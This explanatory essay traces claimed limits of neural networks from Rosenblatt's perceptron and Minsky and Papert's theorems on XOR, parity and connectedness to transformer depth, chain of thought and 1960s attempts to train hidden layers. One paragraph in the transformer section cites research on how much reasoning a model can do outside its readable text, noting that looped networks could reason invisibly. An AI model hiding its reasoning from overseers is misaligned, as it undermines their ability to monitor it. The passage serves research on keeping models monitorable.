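# Claimed limits of neural networks, from the 1960s to the 2010s, and what became of them

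## How neural networks learn, and the ways they were said to fail

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function, normally run on a computer, made up of many small calculating units with adjustable connections between them. A training procedure changes the strengths of the connections a little at a time until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples, so nobody has to write down the rule the network should follow. Systems that recognise speech, sort photographs and write text now rely mainly on these networks.

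Scientists began to experiment with simple neural networks in the late 1950s, but by the 1970s most had lost interest. Enthusiasm returned in the late 1980s and then faded again. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* describes a 2008 Princeton lecture that gave the impression that neural networks were a scientific backwater. Throughout this history, critics, and quite often the people who built the networks, said that the method had reached a limit. A claimed limit is a statement that neural networks cannot, in principle or in practice, do something needed for intelligent behaviour. Judging such a statement requires knowing roughly how a network learns.

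### A unit that sorts mangoes

The basic part of a neural network is the unit, or artificial neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed activation function. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write this as σ(w·x + b), where x is the inputs, w the weights, b the bias and σ the activation function. In the oldest version, the activation function is a threshold, so the unit outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise.

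Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, imagine a shopper who wants to use two features of a mango to predict whether it is good. Colour runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). The shopper has already eaten some mangoes, so knows the correct answer for each, called its label, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad.

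Suppose a unit starts with a weight of 1 on both colour and softness, and a bias of −1. A mango with colour 0.4 and softness 0.5 tasted good. Its total is 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, so a threshold unit outputs 0, which is wrong. Another mango, with colour 0.2 and softness 0.1, tasted bad. Its total is −0.7, so the output is again 0, which is correct this time.

The weights should change, but with a threshold, small adjustments don't show in which direction. Raising or lowering either weight by a hundredth leaves the output for the good mango at 0. The usual solution is to replace the threshold with a smooth activation such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−z), where z is the total. Its output rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Donner, Geary and colleagues (2026) point out in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* that a smooth unit can also give an ambiguous case a value such as 0.64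 or 0.31, while a yes-or-no unit must output 0 or 1, and one wrong output can cause errors in everything that follows. With the sigmoid, the good mango scores 0.475 and the bad one 0.332.

A loss function measures the error. A common choice is the squared difference between output and label, which is 0.276 for the good mango and 0.110 for the bad one, or 0.193 on average. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss rises as that weight increases and everything else stays fixed. With this loss and a sigmoid, the slope is 2(y − t) × y(1 − y) × x, where y is the output, t is the label and x is the input that the weight multiplies (for the bias, x is 1). The gradient is the full list of slopes. Each step changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

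For the good mango, the slopes are −0.105 for the colour weight, −0.131 for the softness weight and −0.262 for the bias. All three slopes are negative, so both weights and the bias should increase. With a step size of 1, they become 1.105, 1.131 and −0.738. The good mango now has a total of 0.269 and an output of 0.567, which is correctly above one half, and its loss has dropped to 0.188.

The step also raised the bad mango's output from 0.332 to 0.400 and its loss from 0.110 to 0.160, although the unit still classifies it correctly. The average loss over the two examples fell to 0.174. Training consists of thousands or millions of such steps, many of which partly undo one another. Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that this method works from a sample of the gradients, which avoids going through every example before each step.

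A single unit draws one straight line across the square of possible mangoes and classifies everything on one side as good. But rock-hard and mushy mangoes are both bad, so one line isn't enough. Three threshold units can solve this problem. One fires when softness exceeds 0.3, another fires when it exceeds 0.7, and an output unit combines their outputs with weights of 1 and −1 and a bias of −0.5. The output unit then fires only for softness between 0.3 and 0.7. The first two units form a layer because they work side by side on the same inputs, and they are called hidden units because they sit between input and output. A network with several hidden layers is called deep.

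The shopper's labels give the correct value for the output unit but not for the two hidden units, which makes it difficult to work out how much each internal weight contributed to an error. This is called the credit assignment problem. Most networks now handle it with backpropagation, which applies the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

A low loss on mangoes already eaten is of little use to the shopper, who needs to judge the next one. Practitioners therefore set aside some labelled examples, called the test set, and use them only to measure performance. They adjust the weights using the other examples, called the training set. Performance on examples outside the training set is called generalisation. Donner and colleagues say that a network that tells dogs, bears and humans apart is guessing if it gets a third of new pictures right, and has learned something if it gets nine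 out of ten right.

### Five questions that critics asked

The claim that neural networks cannot do something may concern any of five questions, and a negative answer to one does not settle the others. *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* (Cohen and Razin, 2024) separates expressiveness (whether networks of reasonable size can represent the functions that real problems require), optimisation (whether simple gradient methods find good weights) and generalisation (why a network with far more weights than training examples does not just fit those examples and fail on others, which is called overfitting). The history adds two more practical questions: whether there are enough data and computing power, and who supplies the correct answers.

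A network may be unable to represent a function at all. A single unit, for example, cannot represent the rule "neither hard nor mushy". As softness rises and colour stays fixed, the unit's total either rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so it cannot be positive in the middle and negative at both ends. Adding a hidden layer removes this limit. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved that one hidden layer with enough units can approximate practically any function as closely as desired. They wrote that a failure in practice must therefore come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not fully determine. The theorem does not give the number of units needed, which might be enormous.

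Even when a network can represent a function, training may not find the right weights. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) tested this with parity in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. The input is a string of zeros and ones, and the label records whether the number of ones in a fixed, secret subset of positions is odd or even. They used a network with one hidden layer, which had ten times as many units as inputs, and proved that a network of this size can represent every such function. As they lengthened the string, accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell. At about 30 inputs, the network did no better than chance within any reasonable training time.

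Conversely, a network's training can be complicated even when what it can represent is simple. Cohen and Razin study networks whose units have no activation function. Such a network can compute only a linear function, however many layers it has. But its loss has many minima and saddle points (level points that are not minima), and on some problems it is unclear beforehand which solution gradient descent will reach.

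A perfect score on the training data does not show that a network will do well on new data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained a network with about 1.65 million weights on small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, and without the usual precautions against overfitting, it reached 100% on the training set and 85.75% on the test set. They then replaced the training labels with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It again reached 100% on the training set, but only 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The network could not have been expected to do better, since random labels contain nothing to learn.

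Doubts about data and computing power have little to do with a network's mathematics. According to Understanding AI, a document-reading network that Yann LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable numbers, while a 2012 image-recognition network with much the same design had 60 million. No chip of the early 1990s could have trained the larger network. So if a network failed on large photographs in 1995, nobody could tell whether the design was bad or the computer was too small.

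Learning from labelled examples also requires people to supply the labels. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled photographs, the organisers paid for three people to look at each image. Besides the expense, critics could object that children seem to learn a great deal without anyone naming each thing they see, so a method that depends on labels at every step looks like a poor candidate for intelligence in general, even if labelling were free.

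### Theorems, conjectures and stalled attempts

Claimed limits also differ in the kind of support they have. Some are theorems about a defined class of networks, others are conjectures about all networks, including ones not yet built, and many are reports that current attempts have stalled. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a long survey of deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) marks which statements are proven theorems and which are proof sketches, empirical laws or open research programmes. Participants in older disputes, or their readers, were often less careful about these distinctions.

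All three kinds of claim have been made about parity. The stall at 30 inputs is a report. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved a theorem that, for any fixed setting of the weights, the variance of the gradient across possible secret subsets is at most G²/2^d, where d is the number of inputs and G measures how sensitive the network's output is to its weights. At 30 inputs, 2^d is more than a billion, so the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the secret one, and following it reveals almost nothing about the answer.

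Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called their results strong evidence that gradient training cannot learn parity, whatever the network. Their formal impossibility result assumes that the learner receives every gradient with a tiny arbitrary error, far below the rounding error of a real computer. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that the broad claim is false without that assumption. Stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in a manageable time if it uses small enough batches of examples and starts from carefully prepared weights, which can be chosen without knowing the secret subset. The theorem about gradients still holds, and so does the report for networks with ordinary starting weights.

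The best-known claimed limit in the field also began as a result about one class of machine and came to be treated as a verdict on all of them. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote *Perceptrons* (1969) to replace loose talk about "parallel" and "local" machines with "a clear, sharp theory". Its theorems concern the perceptron, a network in which only the weights into the output unit are trained. Twenty years later, Hornik and colleagues thought the book conclusive about simple perceptrons but noted that it left open whether networks with more layers might do better. Papert is less solemn in *One AI or Many?*, on the site Daily Papert, where he casts himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, armed with a book "purporting to prove that neural nets could never fill their promise".

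Reports of a stall are logically the weakest of the three, but probably the most useful to someone choosing a research topic. A researcher in the late 1990s could decide to leave neural networks without a theorem, because several years of work on larger images had gone badly. That was good evidence about the methods, data and machines of the time, but it is much harder to say how far it applies beyond them.

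The main claimed limits follow in order of date. A few concern more than one question, and classifying a claim as "conjecture" or "report" sometimes requires judgement.

| Date | Claimed limit | Question | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | No efficient way exists to train hidden units | Training | Report |
| 1969 | A perceptron cannot compute certain simple functions | Representation | Theorem |
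| 1969 | Adding more layers will probably not help | Representation, training | Conjecture |
| Late 1980s | Gradient descent will stick in local minima, or become too slow, on larger problems | Training | Conjecture |
| 1988 | Networks do not explain why anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John" | Representation, generalisation | Conjecture |
| 1989 | Learning a new task wipes out an old one | Training | Report |
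| Early 1990s | Networks with too many weights for their data will overfit | Generalisation | Theorem and conjecture |
| 1991–1994 | The error signal fades on its way back through many layers or time steps | Training | Theorem and report |
| 1990s–2000s | Networks do not work on large, realistic problems | Data and computing power | Report |
| 2000s–2010s | Networks need more labelled examples than people can supply | Source of correct answers | Report and conjecture |

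## What a single trained layer cannot compute

Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, introduced the perceptron in the late 1950s as a machine that could learn to classify simple pictures. A picture consists of input points, each black (1) or white (0). Feature units, which Rosenblatt called association units, each take input from some of the points and output 1 or 0. Their outputs go to an output unit with a threshold. Training changes the output unit's weights but not the connections between the picture and the feature units.

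Rosenblatt's group built a hardware version, the Mark I. It had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and 8 output units. Electric motors turned the dials that stored the weights into the output units, so the part of the machine that learned was a single layer of eight threshold units.

### The learning rule and its guarantee

The learning rule takes one labelled example at a time. If the output is right, the weights don't change. If the output is 0 but should be 1, the rule adds each feature's value to that feature's weight, and in the opposite case it subtracts. An extra feature always equals 1, and its weight acts as a bias that sets the threshold. Unlike gradient descent, the rule doesn't use slopes, so it works with a threshold unit.

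Suppose a unit with two inputs should output 1 when at least one of them is 1. The weights (bias, first input, second input) start at zero, and the rule cycles through the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11. Its corrections change the weights to (1, 1, 0), then (0, 1, 0), then (1, 1, 1) and finally (0, 1, 1). The total is then the sum of the two inputs, which is above zero exactly when at least one of them is 1, so the rule makes no more corrections.

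The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that training will end like this if the two classes are linearly separable, meaning that one straight line, plane or hyperplane can divide them. *Reading Perceptrons* (Liu, 2023) gives a short proof with an explicit bound. Each example's features can be treated as an arrow, and L is the length of the longest one. If some weights, themselves an arrow of length 1, put every example at least a distance γ on the correct side of the divide, the rule makes at most (L/γ)² corrections.

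Each correction moves the weights at least γ further in the direction of that ideal solution, so after n corrections their length is at least nγ. But the rule makes a correction only when the weights misclassify an example, so the change is at right angles to the current weights or partly against them. By Pythagoras, the squared length grows by at most L² each time. Therefore n²γ² ≤ nL², which gives the bound n ≤ L²/γ². For the example above, L² is 3 and γ can be 1/3, so the bound is 27 corrections, and the rule needed four.

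A perceptron will find suitable weights if they exist. But Minsky and Papert (1967) pointed out in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that the large literature on perceptrons seemed to contain nothing about which tasks have such weights.

### Exclusive or

The smallest task without them is exclusive or (XOR), where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single unit has weights a and b and outputs 1 when its total exceeds a threshold θ. The four cases require the following:

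- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle lines gives a + b > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so a + b > θ. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works.

The learning rule never finishes on these four examples. With the same starting weights and the same order of examples as before, it loops from the third round on, and the unit gets every example wrong in every round. Liu notes that with a finite set of examples, the weights stay within a bounded region however long the training continues.

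Adding one hidden unit lets the network compute exclusive-or (XOR). The hidden unit receives both inputs with weights of 1 and has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both are 1. The output unit also receives both inputs with weights of 1, receives the hidden unit's output with a weight of −2, and has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
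|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams explain in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that adding a feature that detects when both inputs are on changes which patterns resemble each other. In two dimensions, no straight line separates 10 and 01 from 00 and 11. A hidden unit that computes this feature adds a third dimension and moves 11 along it, so a plane can separate the two pairs. Backpropagation, which a later section covers, lets a network find such a hidden unit by itself.

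Popular accounts often reduce Minsky and Papert's work to XOR, which a single trained unit cannot compute from the bare inputs alone. But Rosenblatt's machine had feature units, and if the builder happens to wire one of them to fire when both inputs are 1, the classes become linearly separable and the ordinary learning rule will find the weights.

### Order and parity

A perceptron with unrestricted feature units can compute anything, because one feature unit could do the whole task and pass on the answer. In the 1969 book *Perceptrons*, as in their earlier paper, Minsky and Papert therefore limited the number of input points that each feature unit may use. The order of a task is the smallest k for which a perceptron can do the task when each feature unit takes input from at most k points. Each unit may compute any function of its points, and the perceptron may have any number of feature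 units.

Many tasks have a low order. "More than M points are black" has order 1, since the output unit can count the black points. XOR has order 2, and so does "exactly M points are black". For the latter, each black point contributes a weight of 2M − 1, and each pair of black points contributes a weight of −2. With n black points the total is 2Mn − n², which reaches M² only when n equals M. Recognising a solid convex figure has order 3 at most, because a figure fails to be convex exactly when two of its points have a midpoint outside it, and each such check involves three points.

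Determining whether the number of black points is odd, a problem called parity, has the highest possible order. In a picture of N points, at least one feature unit must take input from all N. The proof in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* starts by rewriting every feature unit as a weighted sum of masks, which are units that fire when all the points in a particular set are black. XOR, for instance, is x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, which has the same weights as the network above. No mask needs more points than the original unit used.

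The next step uses symmetry. Shuffling the points of a picture doesn't change how many are black, so a perceptron that computes parity still works if its input wires are shuffled. Adding the totals from every possible shuffling gives another perceptron that computes parity, because positive totals add up to a positive number and totals of zero or less add up to zero or less. In this combined perceptron, all masks of the same size have the same weight.

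The total now depends only on n, the number of black points. The number of masks of size j that fire is the number of ways to choose j points from n, which is a polynomial in n of degree j (n itself for single points, n(n − 1)/2 for pairs). If no mask has more than k points, the total is a polynomial of degree at most k. To compute parity, the total must be above the threshold at n = 1, not above it at n = 2, above it again at n = 3, and so on, so it switches sides N times between n = 0 and n = N. A polynomial that switches sides N times has degree at least N, so k must be N.

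With three points, weights of 1 for single points, −2 for pairs and 4 for the triple separate pictures with an odd number of black points from those with an even number. The totals for 0, 1, 2 and 3 black points are then 0, 1, 0 and 1. The doubling in the size of the weights is unavoidable. If the totals for odd and even pictures differ by at least 1, as they do when all weights are whole numbers, the mask covering all N points needs a weight of at least 2^(N−1) in size. The learning rule changes a weight by 1 per correction, so at 30 points it must make more than 500 million corrections. The convergence theorem still holds here, but it is of little practical help. Minsky and Papert called the effect on such learning machines "practically fatal".

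The same 1967 paper contains a small network that computes parity with no large weights. For a picture of N points, it has N hidden threshold units. The first fires when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. The output unit weights them alternately by 1 and −1, so three black points give 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. This agrees with the theorem, since every hidden unit takes input from all N points.

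Combining two tests of low order can also produce a test of much higher order. If a picture is divided into three equal areas A, B and C, "A has more black points than C" has order 1, and so does "B has more black points than C". Minsky and Papert proved that the order of "both are true" grows without limit as the areas get larger. A network with a hidden layer can easily compute the combined test, because two hidden threshold units can make one comparison each and the output unit can check that both fired.

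### Connected figures

Minsky and Papert cared most about their theorem on connectedness. Two black squares on a grid are adjacent if they share an edge, and a figure is connected if a path through adjacent black squares joins every pair of its squares. People can usually tell at a glance whether a simple figure is connected, but not whether a tightly wound spiral is.

The order of connectedness grows with the size of the picture. To show this, Minsky and Papert used a block of 2m + 1 rows with 4m² squares in each, and made every odd-numbered row solid black. The figure is connected exactly when each of the m even-numbered rows has at least one black square to bridge the rows above and below it.

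Shuffling the squares within an even-numbered row does not change the answer, so by the earlier symmetry argument the perceptron's total can be written as a polynomial in the row counts x₁ to x_m. Its degree is at most k, the largest number of points that any feature unit uses. The total must exceed the threshold when every count is above zero, but not when any count is zero. Minsky and Papert then set each count x_i to (t − (2i − 1))². As t runs through the whole numbers from 0 to 2m, one count is zero whenever t is odd, and none is zero when t is even. The total therefore switches sides of the threshold 2m times, which requires a polynomial in t of degree at least 2m. Its degree in t is at most 2k, so k is at least m.

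For m = 10 the block has 8,400 squares, and some feature unit must have at least 10 inputs. This bound is weak, growing only like the cube root of N, though a note added before the paper went to press raised it to the square root. The result for parity is much stronger, since some feature unit must take every point as input. But even the cube-root bound shows that no fixed limit on the feature units' inputs is enough for pictures of every size.

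Liu sets out the book's proof that a perceptron needs only order 4 to compute a figure's Euler number, which is its number of separate pieces minus its number of holes. The output unit counts the black squares, subtracts the adjacent black pairs and adds the solid two-by-two blocks. A ring of eight squares gives 8 − 8 + 0 = 0, which is right for one piece with one hole. But the Euler number does not determine the number of pieces. It is 1 both for a single blob without holes and for two blobs, one of which has a hole. The book also proves that any yes-or-no question about a figure's topology that a perceptron of bounded order can answer depends only on the Euler number.

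A separate argument applies to feature units that each cover only a small region of the picture, and it uses only four figures. Each figure has three long, parallel black bars. Near the left end, a short link joins the middle bar to either the upper or the lower bar, and a second link does the same near the right end. If both links go up, the lower bar is cut off, and if both go down, the upper bar is cut off. The figure is connected if one link goes up and the other goes down.

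No feature unit is large enough to cover both ends, so moving the left link changes the output unit's total by the same amount wherever the right link is. With both links up, the total is below the threshold. Moving either link down alone connects the figure, so it must raise the total above the threshold. Moving both down adds the two increases, which raises the total even higher. But with both links down the figure is disconnected, and the perceptron should answer no. This is the XOR contradiction again, with the two links as the inputs.

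### What each theorem assumes

All of these theorems are still true, but each depends on an assumption that a network's designer can drop, so none of them proves a limit on neural networks in general.

| Result | Assumption | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| The learning rule stops | The given features make the classes linearly separable | The weights keep changing, as with XOR |
| No unit computes XOR | The unit receives only the two inputs | One hidden unit is enough |
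| Parity has order N | Each feature unit uses fewer than N points, and one thresholded sum combines the features | N hidden units with input from every point are enough |
| The weights for parity double | The features are masks | Counting units need only weights of 1 and −1 |
| The order of connectedness grows | The feature units' inputs stay limited as the picture grows, and one thresholded sum combines the features | Further layers can do the task |
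| Four figures defeat a perceptron | Each feature unit covers only a small region, and one thresholded sum combines the features | Wider units can tell these four apart, but the order theorem still applies |

The final layer of a modern image classifier still computes a weighted sum of features, so the theorems apply to it as much as they did to the Mark I. But training now also shapes the features, and later layers combine the results of earlier ones. The next section covers the book's conjecture that more layers would not help, but many years afterwards Minsky made a more specific claim that can be checked.

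### How many layers connectedness needs

In an online comment, Minsky objected that people who said backpropagation had refuted the book had not read it. He correctly pointed out that the theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, which a better way of finding weights cannot change. He also wrote that networks with more layers can recognise more patterns, but only with an exponential increase in complexity. He thought a multilayer network without loops could not recognise connectedness unless it had about as many layers as the picture has points, but said he had no decent proof of this and would like to see one.

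A standard method does much better. It starts with a table, called the adjacency matrix, that has a row and a column for every point. An entry is 1 if the two points are black and adjacent, or if a black point meets itself, so the table shows which points a path of at most one step can join. Two points are at most two steps apart if some point is within one step of both. Checking every point this way amounts to squaring the matrix, and it gives a new table for paths of up to two steps. Squaring each new table in turn covers paths of up to four steps, then eight, then sixteen.

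Threshold units can carry out each round in two layers. The first layer has a unit for every combination of start, midpoint and end, and each unit fires if both halves of its path exist. The second has a unit for every pair of start and end, and each unit fires if there is a path through at least one midpoint. For the Mark I's 400 points, nine rounds cover paths of up to 512 steps, longer than any path in the picture. Three more layers build the first table, check for two black points with no path between them, and give the answer. The total is 21 layers, whereas Minsky's estimate would suggest about 400.

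Each round needs about N³ units, which comes to roughly 580 million across all rounds for a picture with 400 points. Exponential growth would require something like 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number with 121 digits. So for connectedness, Minsky was wrong about both the number of layers and the number of units. The number of units still grows quickly, however. A picture with a million points would need only 43 layers, but 10¹⁸ units in each round.

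Minsky's estimate does roughly fit a more obvious method, in which a mark starts at one black point and spreads to adjacent black points, one step per layer. A spiral in a 400-point picture can be around 200 steps long, so this method needs about 200 layers of 400 units each, or about 80,000 units instead of 580 million. A builder can therefore use fewer layers by adding units, or the reverse. In 1967 Minsky and Papert had called for a measure of this kind of tradeoff between serial and parallel computation.

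### Depth, loops and written-out steps

They thought connectedness was hard for a perceptron because the task is naturally serial. A perceptron can do many computations in parallel, but it has almost no capacity to build one step on another. Their paper gives a simple serial program that scans a picture point by point and, when it meets a new edge, follows that edge around. The program needs to store only two positions at a time and looks at no point more than three times.

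Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a milder form of the same problem. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or other symbols). In each layer, every position can draw on information from other positions, but the number of layers is fixed, however long the input is. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a slightly idealised transformer can decide whether a path joins two points in any network of n points if it repeats a block of two layers about log₂ n times. The proof uses the doubling method described above, with n³ blank tokens as working space.

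Including the 18 layers that don't repeat, a 32-layer transformer is deep enough for 128 points, and an 80-layer one for about 2.1 billion. But 128 points already require about 2.1 million blank tokens, and no computer could hold the number required for 2.1 billion points.

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this on a different serial task, in which the network must track the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and measured the longest sequence that each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Their fitted curve gives about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers. Widening the network helped far less, since each doubling of the width added about seven rearrangements. At least on this task, training did produce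 networks that used the extra depth.

Minsky's claim of exponential growth is partly true when the number of layers stays fixed. A transformer with a fixed number of layers, whose width or blank working space grows only polynomially (like n² or n³, say), can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that a fixed number of layers of threshold-type units can solve with polynomially many units. Most complexity theorists believe that connectedness in general networks of points lies outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) adds evidence for this from a related model, in which many small machines exchange messages in rounds. It reports that every known method for sparse networks takes about log n rounds, and that researchers now base other results on the conjecture that no method can do better.

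Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, worked out exactly how much blank tokens and repetition add. With a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens, their idealised transformers solve all the problems in TC⁰ and no others. Each time the number of repetitions is multiplied by log n, the transformers move up one level in a standard ranking of parallel problems. *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that blank tokens provide workspace, which can't replace the sequential steps that repetition provides. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), transformers that store numbers with a constant number of digits reach a somewhat weaker class at each level. That shouldn't affect connectedness, because the doubling method uses only "and" and "or", which the weaker class allows.

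A network can also compute in serial steps by writing them down. A language model produces one token at a time, running its layers again for each token with its earlier output as part of the input, so each written step can build on the one before. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth that writes T intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit of T logic gates can. Minsky and Papert's scanning program would suit this format well, because the network could write down its two current positions after every look. By their count, a 400-point picture would take at most 1,200 looks.

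Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Shallow networks learned addition in modular arithmetic without written steps, as the theory predicts for a task that can be done in parallel. On the other three tasks, which researchers believe to be serial and which include working out the output of a logic circuit, networks without written steps needed great depth or failed entirely. With written steps, they succeeded once their depth passed a small minimum. But Merrill and Sabharwal show that about log n written steps add essentially nothing to what a fixed-depth transformer can do, while repeating a block of layers log n times is enough to decide connectedness.

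The limit on a single pass is looser in real models than the term "fixed depth" suggests. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) put upper bounds on the longest chain of basic operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Gemma 3, a family of Google models, the bounds run from 4,490 operations in the smallest version analysed to 11,662 in the largest, though a trained model may use far fewer. The paper also suggests that developers may want to avoid networks with internal loops, because these could carry out long chains of reasoning that don't appear in the text people read.

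## Why researchers gave up on hidden layers in the 1960s

Well before 1969, researchers knew what a single trained layer could not do. In 1961, J. K. Hawkins published a review of learning machines that used exclusive-or (XOR) as its example of a function such a layer cannot compute. Hawkins noted that the share of yes-or-no functions that one threshold unit can compute becomes "vanishingly small" as the number of inputs grows. A unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible functions of two inputs, 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four inputs (about 3%), and only about one in 45,000 functions of five inputs. Hawkins also knew that extra layers remove this limit, but wrote that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate units.

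Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) reconstructs the period from such papers and from interviews with the people involved. Rosenblatt was frank about his machine's weaknesses. It treated two figures as similar if they covered many of the same input points, so a square on the left of the grid did not count as similar to the same square on the right. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections before the final layer efficiently.

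Of the fifteen problems, Rosenblatt was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations, such as one object being inside another. He described the first twelve, including the training of earlier connections, as "mopping-up" operations. Three American groups spent much of the 1960s trying to train earlier connections and found it much harder than he had suggested.

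### Widrow's group at Stanford

In 1960, Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, and his student Marcian Hoff published a learning rule for a single unit they called the Adaline. Rosenblatt's rule depends only on whether the output is wrong. Widrow and Hoff's rule, known as LMS (least mean square), changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the desired value and the unit's total before the threshold is applied.

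They then combined many Adalines into a Madaline. Each unit outputs +1 or −1, and a fixed majority vote decides the answer. Suppose five units have totals of 0.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and −1.4, and the right answer is +1. The vote is three to two for −1, so the machine is wrong. The Madaline rule picks the third unit, whose total is closest to zero, and applies LMS to that unit alone. Once that unit's output changes to +1, the vote is three to two for +1. William Ridgway, another of Widrow's students, found in 1962 that this procedure usually reached a solution if suitable weights existed. The group's largest Madaline had 1,000 adjustable weights.

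The Madaline rule changes the weights of hidden units, so it does solve a small part of the credit assignment problem. But it works only because the vote is fixed. Every unit's vote counts the same way, so if the machine wrongly outputs −1, some of the units that output −1 must change. If the output weights can change too, a hidden unit's output weight may be negative, and then the unit should change in the opposite direction, from +1 to −1. That weight may also be wrong, and its sign may change later in training.

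Widrow described a procedure for two adjustable layers in 1962. It first searched for the smallest set of changes to the hidden units that would correct the answer, and adjusted the second layer only if no such set existed. It worked on a network with three hidden units and one output unit, but came with no guarantee, and the group could not turn it into a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and gave this as the main reason for leaving the field. In another interview, quoted in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024), Widrow says the group "would have given our eye teeth" for something like backpropagation. He added that it would not have worked on their units, which had sharp thresholds.

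Meanwhile, a single unit without a threshold was very useful outside neural networks. By 1967, Widrow's group had used LMS to build antennas that automatically became less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. At Bell Laboratories, R. W. Lucky's team developed filters that adapted to each telephone line, and Widrow estimated that such filters let a line carry four times as much data. Widrow had not found a way to train hidden layers, and by the mid-1960s he had stopped trying.

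### The Minos project

The group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a separate organisation in Menlo Park, began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959. He was travelling the country looking for engineers who could build better adjustable weights than the Mark I's motor-driven dials. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain took up the problem, and from 1960 the US Army paid for a machine called Minos, which stored its weights in magnetic cores.

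Minos had 100 lenses at the front instead of random wiring. They projected copies of the picture through 100 masks, each of which picked out a particular feature. The resulting 100 signals went to 66 hidden units through 6,600 adjustable weights. Fixed majority votes combined the hidden units' outputs, as in the Madaline.

One early test used 75 slides of 15 military map symbols, each in five slightly shifted or rotated versions. Minos was still making about five errors per pass after 75 passes through the slides, when the projector broke. These were errors on the training examples, so the test did not measure how well Minos handled new ones. The group had no digital computer until June 1964, so it had to build hardware to try out most of its ideas.

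Nils Nilsson, who became the group's main theorist, remembered being warned at a job interview in 1961 that neural network research was "premature" and could damage his reputation. In a passage that Liu quotes, Nilsson describes Rosen sitting in his office with pads of squared paper, trying one scheme after another for changing more than one layer of weights. None of them worked. Nilsson wrote in his 1965 book on learning machines that no efficient procedure was known for adjusting the hidden units and the strength of their votes together.

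The army contract ended in January 1966. Rosen recalled that money was running out and that each small improvement was harder than the last. The group decided to build a mobile robot, later named Shakey, and spent eighteen months to two years persuading the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a research funder within the US Department of Defense, to pay for it. Rosen said that some of the people they had to convince disliked perceptrons.

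Shakey belonged to symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit symbols and write rules for manipulating them. The SRI researchers had been impressed by Larry Roberts's 1963 program, which turned photographs of blocks into line drawings and compared the drawings with stored descriptions of shapes. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

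### Rosenblatt's last machines

Rosenblatt, now at Cornell University, kept working on perceptrons. To deal with shifted figures, he studied versions with a second layer of feature units. Units that detected the same feature in different places would each activate the same unit in the second layer, which would respond to the feature wherever it appeared. He reported better generalisation, but still had no efficient way to train the earlier layers.

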